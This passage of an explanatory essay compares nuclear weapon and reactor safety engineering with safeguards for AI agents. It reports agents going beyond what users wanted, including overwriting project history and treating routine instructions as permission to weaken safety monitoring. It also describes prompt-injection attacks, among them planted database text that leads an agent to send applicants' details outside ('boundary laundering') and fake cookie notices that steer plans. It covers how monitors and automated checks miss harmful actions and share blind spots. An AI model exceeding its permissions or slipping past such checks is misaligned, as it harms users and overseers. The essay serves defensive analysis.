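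CaMeL closely resembles the unique signal. Designers of both systems leave one part unanalysed (the wiring in a weapon, the quarantined model in CaMeL) and make sure it cannot issue an order. The main difference is that CaMeL's orders come from the privileged model, which is also a learned system and may misunderstand the user.

The interpreter also has to be correct. Suppose a program starts with the answer "approved" and changes it to "refused" only if an email contains a certain word. The answer depends on the email even if it stays "approved", but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss this dependence and keep the answer labelled as trusted. Programmers can correct such a fault because the interpreter is code they can read.

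### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drop in task completion for newer models in systems where one agent assigns work to several others. The task figures in the table come from 112 jobs in managing industrial equipment, and the attack figures come from a separate test.

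| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 0% |

Flash Lite also failed most of the ordinary tasks in that test, so it probably resisted most attacks because it was too weak to carry them out. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's performance by about five percentage points and prevented no attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. An owner might still want it for the same reason that weapon designers wanted strong links after years without an accidental detonation. The clean record covers only the attacks that someone tried, while the separation gives a reason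 to expect other attacks of the same kind to fail too.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model has to finish its plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds a reference to a second file can read that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan provided for it. Some jobs do not fit the design at all, such as "do what my manager asks in this email", which requires the agent to take orders from untrusted text.

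Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the most difficulty, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do about each screen it might meet, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in an earlier test with text-based tools. Leading models kept at most 57 percent of their usual performance. Attackers could also display a fake cookie notice, which the agent would click because its plan covered cookie notices. In this attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can influence which of the existing steps the agent takes.

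Other software can inspect the plan before any of it is carried out. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a mathematical model and checks every path through it against rules, such as one that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without the security team's approval. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries again. The check is conservative, so it may reject some safe plans.

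### Orders passed between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when protected agents work together. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database that contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a third agent to send. The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted data. But the third treated the coordinator as its user and received the text as part of the coordinator's request, so it followed the planted instruction and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

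They call this "boundary laundering". To prevent it, they give every request two compartments, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. With this change, no attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The share of completed tasks fell by less than one percentage point on average for the two strongest models, but GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points.

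The remedy applies to agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each takes orders from one other agent. Agents that share a notebook or write to each other freely have no fixed boundary for an interpreter to guard.

### Codes and two people

Anyone who knew the unique signal's pattern and had the right equipment could send it. Crawford (2023) distinguishes the danger of an accident from that of an unauthorised person who wants the weapon to detonate. Protecting against such a person requires a secret, and since the 1960s the United States has used coded locks called permissive action links, which Feaver described to the Senate. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons assigned to NATO commands. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so a thief who gets ten guesses before the lock disables the weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

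The two-person rule protects against insiders. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Codes and rules work only if people use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' codes to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

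A digital signature is a good software equivalent of the coded lock. A company can require a programmer to sign each change with a secret key, kept on a separate device, before the live system will accept it. If an agent has no access to the key, nothing it reads or writes can pass for a valid signature. This guards against false orders much better than a password in the agent's instructions, because ordinary software checks the signature. But the signature proves only that someone approved the change, and the programmer may have signed without reading it.

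### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have adopted the principle that a nuclear launch requires a deliberate human act. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Biden signed the US defence act for 2025. According to the database ETO AGORA, section 1638 of the act makes it American policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, interfere with efforts to check messages from commanders, or remove the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

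Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls Section 1638 the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command. Encode, a campaign group, helped develop the section. The claim is fair for legislation, but the Defense Department had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop". Section 1638 doesn't specify how engineers should meet the policy, and the Lima statement has no means of verification.

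According to Encode, the policy lets the military use AI in early warning and strategic communications. If a learned system raised a false alarm like the one in June 1980 and a president believed it, the order to launch would still be deliberate, human and unmistakable. Requiring a human order does little good unless the person giving it can check the warning independently.

### How carefully people approve

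Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

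Programmers who use AI agents now make such decisions many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

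An automated check, which is itself a language model, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, and people probably take more care with their own files. But with a refusal rate of 5 percent, real users could be several times more careful and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

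Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of these rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people do read plans. It is therefore probably better to ask a person to approve one plan than 50 commands, which also favors designs like CaMeL that produce a complete plan before acting.

Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of the active users of the text-based version have written rules that automatically approve some commands. Most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, which in effect removes the safeguard, as setting a code to eight zeros would.

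### When a program gives the permission

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue its way past the check, and the web pages because they might contain planted instructions. This partly applies the idea of incompatibility, since it leaves fewer sources that can imitate permission.

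Permission remains hard to recognise. The check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly classed the action as dangerous but treated something in the user's messages as consent. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had similarly treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. CaMeL would not prevent either problem, because the ambiguous order comes from the user and no attacker is needed.

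The check also allows more attempts than a strong link. When it blocks an action, the agent may try something else, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent kept trying harmful actions and each had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, there would be a 43 percent chance that one succeeded before the third block. Locking after the first block would keep the chance at 17 percent, but it would also stop the agent's work every time the check blocked a harmless action.

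### The price of blocked actions

The owner of an agent faces the always/never dilemma every day. In an invented example, a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the company can run its automated check at either of two settings.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate actions it blocks | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions it misses | 10% | 30% |
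| Legitimate actions blocked per day | About 500 | About 50 |
| Harmful actions that pass per day | 1 | 3 |

The strict setting stops two more harmful actions a day and blocks 450 more legitimate ones, or 225 for each harmful action it prevents. If each mistaken block wastes a dollar of someone's time, the strict setting is worth using when the average harmful action costs more than $225. Harmful actions range from overwriting a scratch file, which costs much less than that, to publishing the customer database, which costs far more.

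Anthropic measured a similar trade-off. The first stage of its check blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of harmful ones. After a second, slower stage reconsidered the blocked actions, the check blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions but missed 17 percent of harmful ones. At the invented company, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions a day and let through fewer than one harmful action. Both stages together, which Anthropic chose to use, would block about 40 and let through one or two.

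To try to avoid the choice, the company could use the strict setting and have an employee review whatever it blocks. The employee would see about 509 requests a day, nine of them harmful. If the employee caught harmful requests only as often as Anthropic's testers did, almost eight of the nine would go ahead, along with the one the check had missed. That is nearly three times as many as under the lenient setting with no review. An employee who knew that the check had objected would probably do better than the testers, but would also have learned from experience that 98 percent of its objections were wrong.

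Weapon designers never had to make this calculation, because a strong link receives a genuine order at most once. It can reject everything else, and lock up after one mistake, with almost no downside. An agent's owner gives it thousands of genuine orders a day, so the agent's lock cannot be as strict.

The owner can get closer to the weapon designers' position by requiring a separate human order only for acts that are both rare and hard to undo, such as erasing a backup or making a large payment. With five such requests a day, the employee would have time to read each one. The bank and the backup server should themselves require the signature. The owner should not rely on spotting these acts in the agent's commands, since an agent that can write its own programs may reach the same result another way.

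## When independent safeguards can be multiplied

The miss rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that one's failure does not make the other's more likely. Suppose an automated check misses 10 percent of the harmful payments that a company's agents try to make, and the employee who approves large payments also misses 10 percent. If the two are independent, 1 percent of the harmful payments will go through. But if a criminal has changed the account number on a familiar supplier's invoice, the payment looks normal, so both safeguards can miss it. If the two safeguards miss all the same payments, 10 percent will go through.

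Fail-safe design and positive control both rely on multiplication to reach very low probabilities. Weapon designers get their figure of one in a million by multiplying the failure probabilities of two safety subsystems, each one in a thousand. Weaver notes that a third such subsystem would give one in a billion, and that engineers can seldom show figures this low for a single device. If the disturbance, the protection system failure and the barrier failure behind a reactor accident each had a probability of one in a hundred, the accident would have a probability of one in a million.

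Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) point out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that this arrangement also lets engineers learn from experience. In 10,000 trials of that example, each of the three events would happen about 100 times, often enough to study, while the accident would have only a 1 percent chance of happening.

### What a small common cause does

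A common cause is a single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose each of two subsystems fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures come from a cause that defeats both. The probability that both fail is then about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at one in a thousand and β at 5 percent, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is less than one in a million, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared failures.

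| Share of each subsystem's failures that defeat both | Probability that both fail | Increase over independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | None |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 2 times |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 11 times |
| 5% | 51 in a million | 51 times |
| All | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 times |

Adding a third subsystem would hardly help if the same cause defeated it too. The probability that all three fail would stay at about 5 in 100,000, although multiplying their individual failure probabilities would give one in a billion. To reach the lower figure, engineers have to find the common cause and remove it.

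### How engineers earn independence

The usual method is to make the safeguards so different that nothing is likely to defeat them all. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) lists ways to do this, including different materials, different forms of energy, separate locations and separate design teams. Two switches made of different metals will not weaken at the same temperature, and a crash that crushes one side of a weapon may leave a switch on the other intact. If two teams design the switches, one engineer's misunderstanding is less likely to end up in both. Brewer also recommends another team to look for connections that the designers missed.

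Identical spares offer much less protection. A vibration once affected all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system and caused a crash.

Human checks are harder to keep independent than switches. Brewer warns that people tend to overestimate how independent redundant safeguards are, and that someone checking another person's work usually doesn't expect to find many errors. Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risks. A factory that adds inspectors may speed up its production line, and Brewer cites childproof medicine bottles that led to more poisonings. Similarly, an employee may review a payment less carefully if they know an automated check has already passed it.

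### Browns Ferry and the reactor study

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around electrical cables. The plant had several safety systems so that if one failed, another could take over. But its builders had broken the rules on keeping the systems' cables apart, and the fire disabled many of the systems together. After five and a half hours the operators lost the last of the eleven relief valves that kept the pressure low, and the only pump still supplying water was too small for the long term. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

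Later that year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, estimated the probability of serious reactor accidents by combining the failure rates of parts. It did not identify fire as an important way for an accident to start. Lewis and colleagues reviewed the study at the commission's request and criticised its "inadequate treatment" of common causes.

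The study addressed common causes in an appendix and about thirty pages of discussion, but the reviewers complained that it looked for them mainly within accident sequences already selected for other reasons. It could therefore miss a sequence that looked negligible if failures were assumed to be independent but became likely once a fire or an earthquake disabled several systems.

The study's treatment of Browns Ferry shows how a calculation can hide a common cause. The last four relief valves failed together because they all drew air from one tank, which ran out. The study treated the timing of this failure as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that it would have happened sooner. The reviewers remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

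The reviewers considered the study's methods sound but its margins of error much too narrow, and they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The electricity industry's research institute was more confident, arguing in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the figures were most likely too pessimistic. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the regulator partly rejected the study in 1979, but the study's reputation recovered because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

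Lewis and colleagues recommended dealing with common causes at the source. Most are known and few enough to list, such as fires, floods, earthquakes, sabotage and human error, and engineers can defend a plant against each. This is good advice for a power station but harder to follow for software, where the common cause may be a mistake that several programmers make separately.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

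In the 1970s computer scientists proposed making software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result, a method called N-version programming. If one of three programs made a mistake, the other two would outvote it. Some supporters thought each version could then be less reliable than usual, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. If the two railway programs gave different results, the signals turned red.

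All of this assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Earlier experiments had found mistakes common to several versions, but their designs did not allow a proper test of independence. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) provided the first strong evidence against this assumption.

The researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification for part of a missile defence system. The program had to examine simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further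 tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested several million times.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

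Some pairs did much worse than the average. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Roughly a third of the Californian program's failures were therefore shared with the Virginian program, although their programmers were strangers.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. The specification was not the cause. The students had also named much the same parts of the problem as the most difficult, so the most likely explanation is that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

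The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer also made mistakes that others shared. Supporters of N-version programming objected, and the researchers defended their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared failures. The National Academies cite a 1992 draft policy in which American nuclear regulators required the designers of new plants to treat software errors as a credible cause of several safety systems failing together.

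Cost had always limited N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models can write many versions cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they will probably be more alike than programs written by students who had never met.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

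*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared mistakes, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

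Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A buyer who chooses the two best models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than expected. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

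These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. This distinction matters because a system that compares answers, like the Gothenburg signals, can still detect a mistake if the two wrong answers differ. But if a monitor that judges an agent's actions fails to recognise a harmful one, the action goes ahead.

More recent studies have found the same pattern in other tasks:

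- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step. Human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.
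- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors in estimating rough quantities had a correlation of 0.59. At that level, averaging 30 models is worth about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

The last figure comes from a standard formula. If N estimates have pairwise correlation r, they are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. As N grows, this approaches 1/r, so with r at 0.59 even a million models would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

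Some of the correlation may come from the tests rather than the models. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer appears to make the same mistake. But a wrong key is unlikely to explain why models from the same company share more mistakes than models from different companies.

### Copies and monitors

A company can run a second copy of a model to check the first, but the copies have the same parameters. Given the same input, their outputs differ only because words are chosen at random. In the study of rough estimates, repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average, so asking it many times removed the scatter but not the error in the average. An attacker who finds a prompt that fools one copy can expect it to fool the others.

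A monitor from another company has different parameters from the model it checks, but it has probably learned from much of the same public text. If a false claim about a drug is common on the internet, both models may have learned it, in which case the monitor will approve the mistake. Developers also train many models towards similar ideas of a good answer, so a harmful action with a polite and plausible explanation may satisfy both.

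*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test of 14 models in which an average of 64.5 percent of a model's errors survived its own check, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them. It also analyzes mathematically a series of imperfect checks that an agent's work must pass. If the checks are independent, each one removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If some errors are harder than others for every check, the early checks remove the easy ones and each later check achieves less.

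Suppose 5 percent of harmful actions are of a kind that no checker recognises, and each checker independently misses 5 percent of the rest. One checker misses about 10 percent of all harmful actions. Two together miss about 5 percent, and a hundred would miss about the same share.

Developers can make a monitor more independent by giving it different information from the agent. Anthropic, for example, doesn't show web pages to Claude Code's automated check. But the check is still a language model, so it may share the agent's misconceptions. A storage server that keeps old versions of files is more independent, because no wording can make it discard them.

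### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers also rely on several layers when they train a model to behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the main training techniques would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques, seven conditions that might defeat them, and argued from published research about each of the 49 combinations. The conditions are:

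- Developers will not accept the technique's cost, called its "safety tax".
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their makers' goals.
- Models secretly cooperate against the people supervising them.
- Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, as when Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
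- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the best | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
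| Debate | Two models argue and a person judges | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns, such as those linked to dishonesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker models, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques are the cheapest to add to current models, but their weaknesses overlap almost completely. All five conditions that defeat learning from human feedback also defeat the other two, so a developer who uses all three is still unprotected against any of those conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but their high cost makes developers less likely to use them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because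 each covers most of the other's weaknesses, though they acknowledge that whether debate works in practice is an open question.

Dung and Mai present this as an exploratory exercise, and they measured nothing. Techniques that share a failure condition may still fail on different occasions. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception, yet one might fail in half of such cases and the other in one in a hundred. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, they list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The overlap among the first three techniques is more convincing than the individual scores, because all three use feedback to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities.

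The comparison leaves out sandboxes, monitoring and safety tests. Some of these are more likely to fail independently of training, since a closed network connection stays closed whatever the model has learned. The results therefore apply more to relying on several kinds of training than to a developer's whole set of safeguards.

### Defence in depth without measurements

AI companies have adopted the nuclear industry's term for layered protection, "defence in depth". According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans to prevent misuse, and OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its safety work. The case for layers is strong because no single layer is good enough. Dung and Mai quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that no current method can reliably prevent "even overtly unsafe outputs".

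Dung and Mai calculate that if ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in 10 billion times. If the failures always coincide, the figure stays at 10 percent. Real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes, and Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to finding out where. Kim and colleagues' figures come from exam questions and job applications, so they are not a direct estimate of how often a company's filter, monitor and trained refusals fail together.

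Layers that share weaknesses can still be worth having. In the weapon example, a second subsystem that shares 5 percent of its failures with the first still makes an accident about 20 times less likely. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. If the two programs with 325 joint failures had run side by side and stopped whenever they disagreed, at most 325 failures would have gone unnoticed, compared with 936 for the better program alone.

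*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found a similar benefit in a simulation. In the area where a single checker was weakest, it missed 76 percent of errors. Four deliberately varied checkers, any of which could reject an answer, together missed 40 percent. Multiplying their individual miss rates would have predicted about 24 percent. The simulation shows how such a gain could arise, but not how large it would be with real models.

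The benefit of adding layers depends on how their decisions are combined. If any layer can stop an action, adding another cannot let more harmful actions through, as long as nobody becomes less careful because of it. With a majority vote, several weak models can outvote a good one, as happened with the questions on Colombian law. But false alarms add up when every layer has a veto. Four checks that each block 1 percent of harmless actions could together block almost 4 percent.

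### Evidence that would justify multiplying

The probability that two safeguards both fail is the first one's failure rate multiplied by the second one's failure rate in cases where the first has failed. This holds whether or not the safeguards are independent, but engineers can use the second safeguard's ordinary failure rate only if they are.

A developer can collect harmful actions that got past the first safeguard and measure how often the second one misses them. If the second stops all of 3,000 such actions, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than one in a thousand. But if the first safeguard fails only once in a thousand attempts, collecting those 3,000 cases takes about 3 million attempts, as many as testing both safeguards together to the same standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,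 therefore argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that aviation requires.

Current AI safeguards fail often enough to make the measurement practical. A monitor that misses 10 percent of harmful actions will fail 3,000 times in 30,000 attempts. The attempts have to resemble those the system will face in use, and some should come from testers who try to defeat both safeguards with one input, as a real attacker would. The developer also has to repeat the test when either model changes, because retraining may introduce a new shared weakness.

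To claim a very low probability of failure, engineers need a reason to believe that the safeguards' failures have no common cause. This is easier to show if at least one safeguard is not a learned system. Suppose a language model checks an agent's requests to delete files and misses 10 percent of the harmful ones, while a separate server keeps a copy of every file and loses one copy in a thousand. A misleading instruction can fool the model but cannot damage the server's disks, so it is reasonable to multiply the two rates and expect about one harmful request in 10,000 to cause permanent loss. If someone gives the agent the server's administrator password, the same instruction could lead it to delete both the file and the copy, and the rates can no longer be multiplied.

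## Predicting how a learned system will respond

A storage server can make up for an unreliable agent because engineers know that the server will keep old versions of files whatever the agent does. Positive control depends on this kind of knowledge, which weapon designers got from the physics of a few simple parts. Nobody understands a large neural network this well, so developers who want to rely on one must get that knowledge another way, such as by mathematical proof or by studying the network's internal workings.

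How much designers need to know about how a learned system will respond depends on the job they give it. Brewer distinguishes passive safety features from active ones. A passive feature, such as a barrier, is already safe without doing anything, while an active one, such as a car's air bag, has to act at the right moment. For an AI agent, a missing network connection is a passive feature, while a trained refusal is an active one because the model has to recognise a dangerous request and turn it down.

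### Proving what a network will do

A test shows what a network does with one input. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, usually that the output stays within certain limits. It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input for which the statement is false), or run out of time.

Suppose a tiny network sets the cooling-water valve on a reactor. Its input is the temperature T in degrees, and it has two artificial neurons, a and b, which output zero unless their sums are positive:

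a = max(0, T − 90)

b = max(0, T − 100)

valve opening in percent = 40 + 4a − 3b

The engineers want to prove that the valve is at least 30 percent open at every temperature from 90 to 110 degrees. The verifier could proceed as follows:

1. Over the whole range, a lies between 0 and 20 and b between 0 and 10. Taking the worst value of each gives an opening of at least 40 + 0 − 30 = 10 percent. This proves too little, because it combines values that never occur together (when b is 10, a is 20).
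2. The verifier splits the range at 100 degrees. From 90 to 100, b is always 0, so the opening is at least 40 percent.
3. From 100 to 110, a is at least 10 and b is at most 10, so the opening is at least 40 + 40 − 30 = 50 percent.

Both halves pass, so the statement is true at every temperature in the range, including those nobody has tested. If training had produced 25 instead of 40 in the formula, the verifier could have returned 90 degrees as a counterexample, because the valve would then be only 25 percent open.

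The proof covers only the network's arithmetic. The engineers still have to know that a 30 percent opening supplies enough water and that the thermometer is accurate.

Larger networks are hard to verify because each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of these by calculating bounds, as in the first step, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

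### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. One of its standard tests is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked them, some proofs took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition had a time limit of just under two minutes (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

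Eleven teams entered the neural network verification competition, up from the eight reported the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This 94 percent success rate partly reflects the choice of problems, because the entrants vote on which sets to include.

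The networks ranged in size from 275 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and some of the statements about it concerned changes to a single pixel. Two other image classifiers used the transformer design, as language models do. They had only about 70,000 parameters because the team that supplied them had cut them down to make verification feasible. They labelled only about 60 percent of pictures correctly. Even O'Brien and colleagues' small language models had 6.9 billion parameters.

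Most of the statements about images are also modest, claiming only that a picture's label won't change if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. One classifier labelled 83.5 percent of its test pictures correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66 percent of the test pictures that the correct label would survive changes of up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57 percent of all the test pictures correctly, and 35 percent both correctly and provably. These proofs cover small changes to pictures that the engineers already have, so they would not help when a car encounters a lorry unlike any in its test set.

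The closest thing to a chatbot in the competition is a pair of small networks that classify sentences, one of them for medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers then reword the sentence in many ways, draw a box around the resulting numbers, and use the verifier to try to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

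Verifiers make mistakes too. One entrant gave 955 incorrect results or invalid counterexamples, partly because of a last-minute bug, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, although its developers had an AI agent, Claude Code, write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every verifier to write out its proofs so that a simpler program could check them.

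### Guaranteed safe AI

The valve proof is about the network's output, but the engineers ultimately care whether the reactor explodes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework for guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts, which for the reactor might be:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of what each output would cause, such as how fast the reactor heats up at each valve opening.
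- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, such as a pressure that never exceeds 10 bar.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

As in run-time assurance, the verifier can check each action the AI proposes, so nobody has to understand the AI or predict what it will propose next. The difficulty is then in the world model, which has to predict what each action will do.

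Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where none is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. The valve proof reaches level 5 because the valve stays 30 percent open whatever happens outside the network. Level 1 covers simulators that nobody can read, level 3 covers models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 covers models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

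Narrow versions of the framework already work. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers, for which engineers can write the world model by hand. Another example is the calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues studied. For a general-purpose agent, the framework is still a research programme. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice would be hard for them to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

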